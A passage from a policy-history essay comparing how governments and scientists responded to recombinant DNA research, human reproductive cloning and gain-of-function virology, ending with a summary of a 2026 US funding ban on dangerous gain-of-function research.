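Committees in both chambers approved a major bill, the Senate's in July 1977 and the House's in the spring of 1978, but neither bill reached a floor vote. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, attributed the first year's failure to the amount of administrative detail in the 1977 bills. Every clause attracted amendments, and the bills lost momentum. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman also blamed scientists who did not understand administrative law and saw any federal role as repression. He wrote that no one had ever disputed using NIH's safety standards. That somewhat overstates the agreement, given the proposal for a total halt, but it does seem true of the main bills.

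The House bill of 1978, an attempt to rescue federal legislation, would have applied the NIH standards to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed it, but pre-emption was still unresolved. Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, Harvard would not support a bill that let them, and aides thought the Senate would not pass one without some federal override. By June 1978, Chira reported, people on Capitol Hill were saying Kennedy had lost enthusiasm for his own bill. He and another senator had asked the administration whether it could impose the guidelines under an existing public health law. A last, narrower bill in 1980 would only have required laboratories outside the guidelines to report their work, and Congress did not act on it either.

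The perceived danger also shrank while Congress argued. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium. Many scientists told public hearings that they had at first exaggerated the hazard. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and a critic of the research, replied that NIH was weakening its rules without any programme to measure the risks. The evidence about K-12 was reasonably good but covered only that strain.

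### What industry changed

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines with recombinant bacteria. At first the new industry strengthened the case for a statute, because NIH's rules did not bind privately funded companies. Supporters of the bills pointed to this gap. Protesters at the National Academy's forum in March 1977 carried a sign that read "public debate before private profit".

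Companies then did much to close the gap themselves. Grace found that companies apparently always followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. Stanford said it would require companies that licensed its patent to comply. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee.

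Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products was what finally made people lose interest in a ban. The dates support this only in part. Kennedy's bill had stalled by October 1977. Genentech announced its first human hormone from bacteria, somatostatin, that December, and human insulin in September 1978. These successes cannot explain why the Senate failed to act in 1977, though they may have contributed to the House bill's failure in 1978. But newspaper readers had heard about bacterial insulin in May 1974, so the expectation of medicines could have weakened support for a ban from the start. No vote or speech in the record shows how much effect it had.

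### What the pause cost

The voluntary pause lasted seven months and covered two classes of experiment. The rules that followed delayed research longer. One sympathetic participant, Walters, estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed research by two or three years at most.

The limits on research hurt some scientists more than others. Mertz could have been the first to clone a gene in bacteria. While she and Berg held back from tumour viruses, Cohen and Boyer did the first cloning with plasmids and became the legal inventors. Harvard scientists said they lost a discovery to a team at the University of California during the Cambridge moratorium. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who was also trying to clone insulin, ended up working in a P4 laboratory in Britain.

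Competition also strained compliance. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco cloned rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March and destroyed them only later. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Compliance had been universal during the earlier pause, which was short and came when no product was in sight, but it broke down once laboratories were racing to produce insulin. Genentech won that race without breaking the rules. The guidelines were strictest about natural animal DNA, so the company had chemists build an artificial insulin gene.

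But Grace credits Asilomar with improving laboratory safety in general. Scientists from other fields had been handling microbes carelessly.

### Three explanations of the outcome

Participants and historians disagree about the effect of the publicity. Berg argued that scientists won trust by drawing attention to a danger in their own work, stopping it and accepting strict rules, and that they would not have had this trust if someone else had raised the issue against them. Grace largely accepts this and counts the avoidance of regulation among the meeting's results, but much of the evidence comes from Berg's and Baltimore's recollections, decades later, of a meeting they had organised.

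The record does not fit the claim about trust very well. Kennedy was complaining two months after Asilomar, Cambridge stopped some of the work the following year, and by March 1977 a federal law looked almost certain. Candour probably helped indirectly, because the warning led to Asilomar and Asilomar led to the guidelines. Once these were in force, the main bills would have required few safety measures that most laboratories were not already taking, so Congress lost little by letting them die. On this account, the scientists did more to make a law unnecessary than to reduce the demand for one. It is impossible to tell whether the pause itself lowered the chance of a statute, as the self-regulation inequality requires, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without it.

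Watson came to the opposite view, that he and his colleagues had frightened people for nothing. As far as anyone can now tell, he was right about the hazard, and Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. But the reassuring evidence about K-12 came mostly after 1975, and Walters argues that in 1973 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk. Watson's claim that the scientists' warning spread alarm is easier to support. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that many critics became less tolerant once they realised what dangers the scientists at Asilomar had discussed. The Cambridge council also used the scientists' scale of danger, halting P3 and P4 work and letting other work continue.

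Still, the Berg letter was one of several sources of alarm. Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro had warned the public about genetic manipulation in 1969, when they announced they had isolated a gene. A building project and a newspaper story set off the Cambridge hearings two years after the letter. If Berg's group had kept quiet, other scientists would probably have raised the issue, though perhaps later and without guidelines to offer.

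A third group of critics focuses more on who took part in the decision than on whether the scientists should have spoken. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky objected to the choice of participants, the limits on discussion and the handling of dissent. The historian Susan Wright showed that many people objected to the draft guidelines in 1976, some because the public had too little say, and that NIH published the rules much as its experts had recommended. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut is among those who fault the meeting for reducing ethical and social questions to technical risk. These critics rely on undisputed facts. Berg chose the guests, Baltimore announced what they would not discuss, and the organisers did not want to vote.

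A wider meeting may not have produced different safety rules. In Cambridge, a board with no research scientists studied the hazards for months and settled on rules close to the NIH guidelines. That weakens the critics' case on safety, but it also suggests that scientists had less to fear from lay people than they thought. Because the board was judging hazards, its decision is weak evidence of what the public would have said about engineering human beings or about who should profit.

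Berg and Baltimore agree with the critics that narrowing the agenda mattered. Both told Grace that the meeting worked because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same method would not suit a dispute like the one over stem cells. Experiments on K-12 could settle whether the bacteria would survive in the gut, and NIH could then relax its rules, but no experiment could have settled who should own the technique. Berg knew about Stanford's patent application before Asilomar and, Yi reports, worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the scientists at the meeting learned of the application only afterwards.

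## Human reproductive cloning, 1997 to 2005: announcements met with bans

Almost nobody in the field defended human reproductive cloning. Ian Wilmut, whose team at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh made Dolly the sheep, told the US Senate in March 1997 that he and his colleagues thought cloning a human would be unethical (Price, *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*, 1998). Seachrist reported that the American biotechnology and drug industries said they could accept a ban on cloning a child if it left other research alone. Several American states and many other countries banned reproductive cloning, but Congress tried and failed to do so in 1998, 2001 and 2003.

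### Five triggers

Between 1997 and 2002, five events brought cloning to lawmakers' attention. Most of the American dates in the table come from *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams 2005), a briefing for Congress.

| Trigger | What officials and lawmakers did next | What was already in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, February 1997 | US funding ban in March; three bills in Congress; European draft protocol by July; Californian moratorium in October | A ban on health department money for creating embryos, since 1996; a European call to forbid cloning, since 1986 |
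| US bioethics commission's advice, June 1997 | Clinton's bill, sent to Congress the same month | The three bills of March 1997 |
| Seed's announcement, December 1997 to January 1998 | Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority; new bills in Congress and the states; failed Senate vote in February | Clinton's bill; earlier federal and state bills; the European protocol, already adopted |
| Antinori and Zavos's plans, 2001 | House hearing in March; House vote for a total ban in July | The dispute over research cloning, since 1998; a new dispute over stem cells |
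| Clonaid's claim of a birth, December 2002 | House vote for a total ban in February 2003 | A nearly identical bill that the House had passed in 2001 |

Dolly brought the fastest response. Clinton asked his bioethics commission for advice within hours of the news on 24 February, according to the Congressional Research Service (1998), and banned federal funding for human cloning eight days later. The Dickey Amendment, a clause in the annual spending bills since January 1996, already barred the federal health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research. Clinton's order extended the ban to embryos meant for implantation and to every federal agency.

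The commission reported in June. Its *Recommendations of the Commission* called any attempt to clone a child "morally unacceptable" at that time because the technique was unsafe. The commission asked Congress to ban such attempts for a limited period, regardless of who funded them, but not to restrict the cloning of animals, cells and DNA sequences. It left open whether the country should ever allow human cloning. Clinton based his unsponsored bill on this advice.

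Seed changed the mood in Washington, although he had no laboratory, no medical degree and little money. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, several prominent science journalists thought so little of his plan that they refused to cover it. Representative Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican whose own bills had sat in committee since March 1997, called Seed "an inadvertent ally of my efforts" in Salon's *The man who would be god* (1998). Within weeks, members of Congress introduced six more bills, but only four were distinct, because *Is There a Right to Clone?* (Andrews 1998) lists two pairs as the same bill under different numbers.

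In 2001 Panos Zavos, of the University of Kentucky, and Severino Antinori, who directed a fertility clinic in Rome, were planning to help infertile couples have cloned children. Zavos testified at a House committee hearing on 28 March. On 31 July the House voted 265–162 for a bill by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, that would have banned human cloning for any purpose. The two men's publicity probably prompted the hearing, but the link to the vote is weaker. Weldon's bill would also have outlawed cloning embryos for research, which was unrelated to their plans, and the House passed it during a national debate over federal money for stem-cell research.

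Clonaid was a company founded by the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth by genetic engineering. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, but it never released the genetic tests it had promised. Two months later the House passed Weldon's bill again, by 241 votes to 155. The announcement may have hastened the vote, although Weldon would have had to reintroduce the bill anyway because a new Congress had just begun. It does not seem to have won the bill any support, since the text was essentially the same as in 2001 and the share of votes in favour slipped from 62% to 61%.

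### The European protocol

EBSCO's *European Nations Sign a Treaty Opposing Human Cloning* wrongly states that European officials wrote the Council of Europe's protocol in response to Seed. The mistake is easy to make because the signing came six days after his radio interview. Johnson and Williams misdate the signing to 1 December 1998, probably because someone read the European date 12/01/98 (12 January) in the American order.

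The Council's own documents give this sequence:

- In 1986 its parliamentary assembly called on governments to forbid the creation of identical human beings by cloning.
- In May 1997, after the uproar over Dolly, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asked its bioethics experts for an opinion.
- In June the experts proposed a binding protocol.
- On 11 October the heads of state and government told the ministers to adopt one "as soon as possible", in the Council of Europe's *Final Declaration and Action Plan* (1997).
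- On 6 November the ministers adopted it, according to the Council of Europe's *Communication on the activities of the Committee of Ministers* (1998).
- On 5 December Seed described his plan at a symposium in Chicago.
- On 12 January 1998 the first nineteen countries signed.

The ministers had therefore adopted the ban a month before Seed told even his colleagues about his plan. He did not affect its breadth either, because the signed protocol uses the wording the experts had agreed in June 1997, which prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another". The Associated Press thought the signing took on "a greater significance" because of Seed, and he may have persuaded one or two hesitant governments to attend. If he created any pressure to ratify, it did not last. By mid-2004, 29 countries had signed but only 14 had ratified.

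Dolly's effect was much larger. The assembly's 1986 request had produced no treaty devoted to cloning in eleven years, but the ministers adopted one less than nine months after Dolly was announced. According to the Council of Europe's record, the assembly praised them in September 1997 for reacting quickly to the "public uproar" over the sheep. Europe might still have banned human cloning without Dolly, since the assembly thought an article in the Council's new biomedicine convention already banned it implicitly, but an explicit ban would probably have come later.

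Britain and Germany did not sign the protocol. Germany considered it weaker than its own law, which forbade all research on human embryos. The Associated Press reported that Britain found it too strict, but according to *Human rights convention embraces ban on cloning* (Laurance, 1998), the British health department welcomed it. The British government later told Parliament that only countries that had signed the biomedicine convention could sign the protocol, and that it was still consulting on the convention's research provisions. The Associated Press's account and the government's may both be partly right, since Britain did not object to the cloning ban but wanted to protect embryo research.

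### The American state bills

Kaeser, in *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated*, counted 40 bills to ban human cloning in 22 states between January and March 1998. She wrote that they began to appear almost immediately after Seed's announcement, but some states had started earlier. California's legislature adopted a five-year moratorium on 4 October 1997, through a bill dating from March. Andrews's list of bills pending in April 1998 includes five 1997 bills from Illinois, New Jersey, New York and South Carolina.

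The count is also inflated because most state legislatures start their sessions in January, when many bills appear in any year. Seed almost certainly caused some of the 40 bills, but nobody can say how many.

Few of these proposals became law. By early 2002, five states, including California, had explicitly banned some or all human cloning, according to Sonfield. Later laws tended to be broader. Of the first five states, only Michigan and Virginia banned the creation of cloned embryos for research. Johnson and Williams list five more states that had passed laws by March 2004. Four of them (Arkansas, Iowa, North Dakota and South Dakota) also banned research cloning, while New Jersey expressly allowed it. By then the argument was mainly about embryos, so the broader bans were probably more a response to the stem-cell dispute than to anyone's plan to clone a child.

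### The FDA's claim of authority

Seed's announcement had its clearest effect on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Warns Against Human Cloning Attempt* reports that the agency's acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, claimed authority over human cloning on 19 January 1998, after reviewing the question for several weeks.

Industry had asked for this in a letter of 13 January, in which Carl Feldbaum, president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, urged the health secretary, Donna Shalala, to use the FDA's powers against Seed's proposal. He told Seachrist that he hoped it would give the industry "a bit of breathing room before Congress starts in earnest." The letter may only have encouraged officials to do what they already had in mind. The White House spokesman had said the week before that the FDA might have jurisdiction, and the agency had published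 a framework for regulating cells and tissues in February 1997. But Richard Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told the President's Council on Bioethics at its 2003 session *Biotechnology and Public Policy* that the claim of jurisdiction began as an answer on a radio call-in show.

The agency later gave publicity as its reason for repeating the claim. In October 1998 it wrote to the boards that review medical research "because of reports in the media" (FDA, *Letter about Human Cloning*, 1998). It sent a similar reminder to research organisations on 28 March 2001, the day of the House hearing, and again cited press reports (FDA, 2001).

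Under the rule, a researcher who wants to clone a person must first file the application that a company files before testing a new drug on people. This works like a moratorium because the FDA said it would refuse permission until someone had answered the main safety questions. The rule's legal basis is doubtful. Price argued that the FDA would have to classify cloning as a drug, a medical device or a biological product, and that none of these classifications would be defensible. The agency also acknowledged that it could rule only on safety, not on whether cloning should be illegal altogether.

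### Why Congress never passed a ban

In February 1998 senators introduced two rival bills. Christopher Bond and Bill Frist, both Republicans, wanted a permanent criminal ban on using the technique that produced Dolly to make a human embryo for any purpose. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, wanted to ban cloning a child for ten years but leave research cloning legal.

The Republican leader, Trent Lott, brought the Bond–Frist bill to the floor eight days after its introduction. On 11 February, a motion to end Feinstein's filibuster of the bill failed, with 42 votes for and 54 against; it needed 60. Twelve Republicans voted no, including the conservative Strom Thurmond. The Feinstein–Kennedy bill died in committee.

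Opponents of the Republican bill included drug and biotechnology companies, universities, patient groups and abortion-rights organisations. They argued that it would outlaw research that might lead to treatments for Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and cancer. In January a coalition of 50 groups had warned Clinton that a badly drafted ban could endanger medical research, California Healthline's *Human Cloning* reported. The anti-abortion National Right to Life Committee objected just as strongly to the Democratic bill. Its legislative director wrote that the bill would legally allow scientists to experiment on cloned embryos "so long as they are killed" before implantation.

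The Center for Public Integrity attributed the defeat largely to industry money. It found that the Biotechnology Industry Organization spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying between July 1997 and December 1998, and Genentech more than $1 million. Those totals cover all their lobbying, not just lobbying on cloning. Some supporters of the bill blamed haste instead. Richard Doerflinger, who worked on the issue for the Catholic bishops, called the vote "ill-advised", and a campaigner for a ban said the bill was poorly drafted.

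Seed may therefore have hurt the campaign for a ban even though he also helped it. His radio interview brought a stalled issue to a Senate vote in 36 days, but senators voted on a hurried text. Still, a bill drafted more slowly would probably not have done better. Supporters of a total ban had three more years to improve their draft before the House vote of 2001, and the Senate still did not pass it.

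A more lasting obstacle was the way each side ranked the possible outcomes:

- Opponents of embryo research preferred a total ban to no law, but they preferred no law to one that banned only reproductive cloning, because it would have let scientists create cloned embryos and required their destruction.
- Supporters of research preferred a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but they preferred no law to a total ban.

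Both sides opposed cloning a child, but no law passed because 41 senators can sustain a filibuster, so each side could block the other's bill. Supporters of the Bond–Frist bill doubted that industry wanted any ban. Joe Pierle, who helped draft the bill, said that industry representatives would not offer "any constructive proposal". Feldbaum, however, had publicly said he could support a ban on cloning a child if it overrode state laws, expired after a set period and listed the research it protected. An industry that wanted no law would also have opposed the total ban, so the stalemate would have occurred either way.

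The Senate stalemate continued after Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, made research cloning less hypothetical by announcing in November 2001 that it had cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. None of the embryos grew beyond six cells. In January 2002 the US National Academies recommended an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, with a review within five years, and said research cloning should remain legal. That July, all the members of Bush's council on bioethics opposed reproductive cloning, but they voted 10–7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The moratorium won a majority only after two members who saw no ethical problem with the research switched sides to allow more discussion.

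In February 2003 the House voted 231 to 174 against an amendment that would have kept research cloning legal. The Senate again had two competing bills, one from Sam Brownback and one from Orrin Hatch, both Republicans, and neither became law. Both bills set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, so the disagreement was entirely over what to forbid.

The FDA's claim also made a statute seem less urgent. Industry and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine argued that Congress did not need to act because the agency already had the power to stop a cloner. The United States still has no federal criminal ban. According to the FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*, the technique remains legal because no federal law addresses it, though researchers cannot use federal money for it.

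### Britain and the United Nations

The British government had assumed that its 1990 embryo law already prohibited reproductive cloning. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged this in court, and on 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed that the law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. Ministers had already promised an explicit ban in April, so the ruling mainly affected the timing. The ruling created the emergency, though Antinori's plans may have made the gap in the law look more dangerous.

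The act carries up to ten years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue* (2004). It forbids placing a cloned embryo in a woman and leaves research cloning to a licensing authority. Parliament could pass such a narrow law quickly because it had already debated embryo research. In December 2000 the House of Commons had voted 366–174 to allow such research for a wider range of medical purposes, which made it possible to license research cloning. The authority granted the first licence in August 2004, to a centre in Newcastle.

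The dispute at the United Nations went much as it had in Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and hardly any government defended the practice. Costa Rica, with American support, then asked for a treaty against all human cloning, while Belgium led the countries that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80–79 to postpone the question. A year later the delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to an Italian proposal for a nonbinding declaration.

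The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, but governments could disagree about which forms those were. The declaration did not oblige any state to change its laws. The United States voted for it, while Britain voted against it and continued to license research.

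Despite the uproar, only 23% of 192 countries prohibited reproductive cloning and 16% prohibited research cloning, according to a November 2003 survey cited by Johnson and Williams.

### Was a ban justified?

Foolish announcements such as Seed's and Clonaid's can prompt sensible laws, and there were independent reasons to ban reproductive cloning. The many failures before Dolly and experiments on cattle both gave reason to expect that cloned children would be injured. Andrews reports that some calves cloned from embryonic cells weighed up to 180 pounds at birth, compared with a normal 75, and that 18 to 20% died after birth. The US bioethics commission thought the physical risk might justify a prohibition even if people had a fundamental right to try to have children by cloning.

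The Council of Europe argued that cloning is morally wrong because it lets one person fix another's genetic make-up in advance and treats the child as an instrument. It thought cloning would be wrong even if nobody meant to use the child for anything.

Robertson (2012), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases be Prohibited*, accepts the safety objection but argues that it should lapse once scientists can clone people safely. He thinks society should then allow infertile couples to use cloning as they use IVF or donated eggs. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban based on safety alone, and it supports the expiry date the commission wanted. It does not answer the moral objection, though opponents of cloning had trouble stating that objection. The members of Bush's council all rejected reproductive cloning but could not agree on why.

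Scientists who accepted a narrow ban objected to the other work the bills would stop. Feldbaum pointed out that Ehlers's bills did not define their scientific terms and might have outlawed the routine laboratory copying of genes and cells. Kaeser, writing for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, thought the Bond–Frist bill would hinder research on infertility and birth defects. That follows fairly directly from a ban on making embryos by this technique. Her concern that the bill could also impede the development of contraceptives is more speculative, because it assumes that officials would go on to treat every early embryo as a person.

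Supporters of a total ban replied that a narrow ban would be impossible to enforce, because once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, someone could easily implant one in secret. Britain addressed this risk by licensing and inspecting the laboratories, an option largely missing from the American bills. Licensing could not have satisfied people who regard a cloned embryo as a human being, because for them ending the research was one of the main purposes of a ban.

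## Gain-of-function virology, 2011 to 2026: from a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told an influenza conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately obtained a similar result. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but few people had caught it, because it does not pass easily from person to person. A version that spread easily could cause a pandemic. NIH had funded both projects. The argument over them brought the term "gain of function" into public policy debates that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

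Fouchier himself made the result sound alarming. He told the Malta audience that someone had talked him into doing something very stupid, and in November he told the magazine *Science* that the virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. He also defended the work, saying he thought it proved that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus and would help health officials recognise the danger signs. By February 2012 he was saying that the virus spread less easily and killed less often than the coverage implied, but his first description had already spread worldwide.

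The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, read both papers before publication. Its chairman, the anthrax researcher Paul Keim, told *Science* he could not think of a more frightening pathogen. In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never asked journals to withhold results before, and it could not make them comply. In March 2012, after the two teams had revised their papers, the board voted to support publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12–6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

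### The flu researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012, while the board's request still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. They said that the research was safe and important, and that they needed time to explain its benefits and let governments consider what rules should govern it. The pause lasted a year.

Unlike the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, the flu researchers' pause began after they had their results, when the public argument was already under way, and they left it to governments to propose a remedy. Berg's group had held back before anyone did the experiments they feared, and their letter proposed a committee and guidelines.

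US officials produced rules during the pause and just after it. In March 2012 they told federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to look for seven kinds of worrying result, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. When the researchers ended their pause in January 2013, they asked colleagues with American funding to wait until the United States had settled its conditions. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the government published conditions for funding H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's a month later, along with a draft policy for reviews by universities. The H5N1 controversy had therefore led to workable regulation without a ban on the work.

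### Accidents in 2014 and a pause in funding

Three accidents at American government laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. Workers then found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's main campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks.

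On 17 October 2014 the White House suspended new federal funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. It cited the recent accidents, although none of them had involved gain-of-function research. Much as Kasperson and colleagues would have predicted, the accidents mattered because of what they implied about other laboratories. If the country's leading public health agency could lose track of anthrax and H5N1, people had less reason to trust any laboratory with a virus deliberately made more transmissible.

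Officials meant the pause to last only until they had a way to review such projects. The biosecurity board finished its advice in 2016. In December 2017, under the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework that let funding resume. Under it, a department-level panel would weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals.

The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them to proceed unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. NIH staff decided which projects to send to the panel, so the small number of reviews could mean either that few projects were dangerous or that NIH did not refer the ones that were.

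### COVID-19 and the 2024 policy

The COVID-19 pandemic turned a specialists' argument into a political one. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses. Some people concluded that the virus had come out of a laboratory, others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals, and the dispute has never been settled.

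Britschgi reports that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the HHS panel never reviewed it after 2017. NIH officials denied that the experiments met the definitions in force. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the bat viruses in the American-funded studies were only distantly related to the pandemic virus. The studies therefore do not show that the research caused the pandemic, but they do show that the review system could miss work many people would have expected it to examine.

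In May 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy, which Science attributed to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. It merged the rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens with those for "dual-use" research, which someone could misuse as a weapon. The policy would require special review for more projects than before, but fewer than a 2023 proposal would have.

Both camps could accept the 2024 policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he complained that the government would tell the public too little about the projects it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, was also broadly positive. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, belonged to a third group that had long wanted binding limits. Their main objection remained,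 because NIH and the other funders would still decide which experiments needed the stricter review.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy never took effect. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The sequence in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) is more convincing than Britschgi's January date for the suspension, since NIH withdrew its own instructions for the policy only on 7 May.

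The immediate cause of the funding ban was a change of government. Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had both said that gain-of-function research created the pandemic virus. At the signing, Bhattacharya argued that such research did not protect anyone from pandemics and might start one by accident.

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", where the results could have significant consequences for society. It called for an immediate end to federal funding of such work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. Projects in the United States would stop at least until the new policy was ready. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which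 earlier policies had not covered. An earlier draft had reportedly banned all federal funding of such work immediately.

NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work two days later. In June it told the researchers it funded to check their projects by the end of the month, and in July it suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

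Opponents of gain-of-function research were also unhappy with the list, because it included almost no virology. Ebright told Britschgi that the NIH officers in charge of virology grants had "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report their own projects. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the order's definition and were still running. If he was right, NIH had stopped the wrong research, although his count depends on how the order's broad definition is read.

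The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until he lost that job in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments inside NIH were mostly about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the review on national security grounds. The final policy came more than ten months late.

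### The policy of July 2026

The White House approved the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal funding. The text published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, divides research into four categories.

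| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it does not fall in the prohibited category |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed only after officials have assessed the threat and the institution's oversight |

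Research has to meet two conditions to count as dangerous. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven results, and it must also be capable of causing significant harm to society, such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious damage to farming. Apart from the two results already mentioned (greater transmissibility and the return of an extinct pathogen), the list covers:

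- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.

The new rules can apply to any microbe or biological toxin, while earlier rules applied to named pathogens or to pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

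The boundary between the first two categories is unclear. A project can go to review if it has "the potential" for a listed result, meaning that experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". A project with a "substantial risk" of the same result is ineligible for funding, but the policy does not define "substantial". A footnote adds that officials should weigh the harm against any contribution to vaccines or treatments, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the ban covers a given experiment.

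A researcher first judges which category a proposal belongs to and certifies that judgment in writing. If the research might be dangerous, a committee at the researcher's institution helps analyse its risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the prohibited results. The plan then goes to a single national review body, whose members include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The reviewers normally have 90 days to make a recommendation. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names and an annual report on their recommendations. Officials can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

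Funding agencies still control part of the review process, although Bhattacharya has said they will no longer mark their own homework. They set up the review body, help decide which proposals it sees and make the final funding decision. The reviewers have one check on proposals that nobody flags. Each year they may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers certify that their work is not dangerous.

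Researchers who find that their project may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report such work, and their institutions, can lose their current grants and any new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements will also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the law on false claims against the government, so falsely certifying compliance could lead to a lawsuit.

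The policy does little to restrict privately funded research. Institutions that take federal life-science funding must report any dangerous work they do with other funds, but the government only "strongly" encourages them to stop it. A company with no federal funding does not have to report such work. According to the policy, ending all such research would require a statute. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology. The White House must review the policy at least every four years.

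### A slow start and a mixed reception

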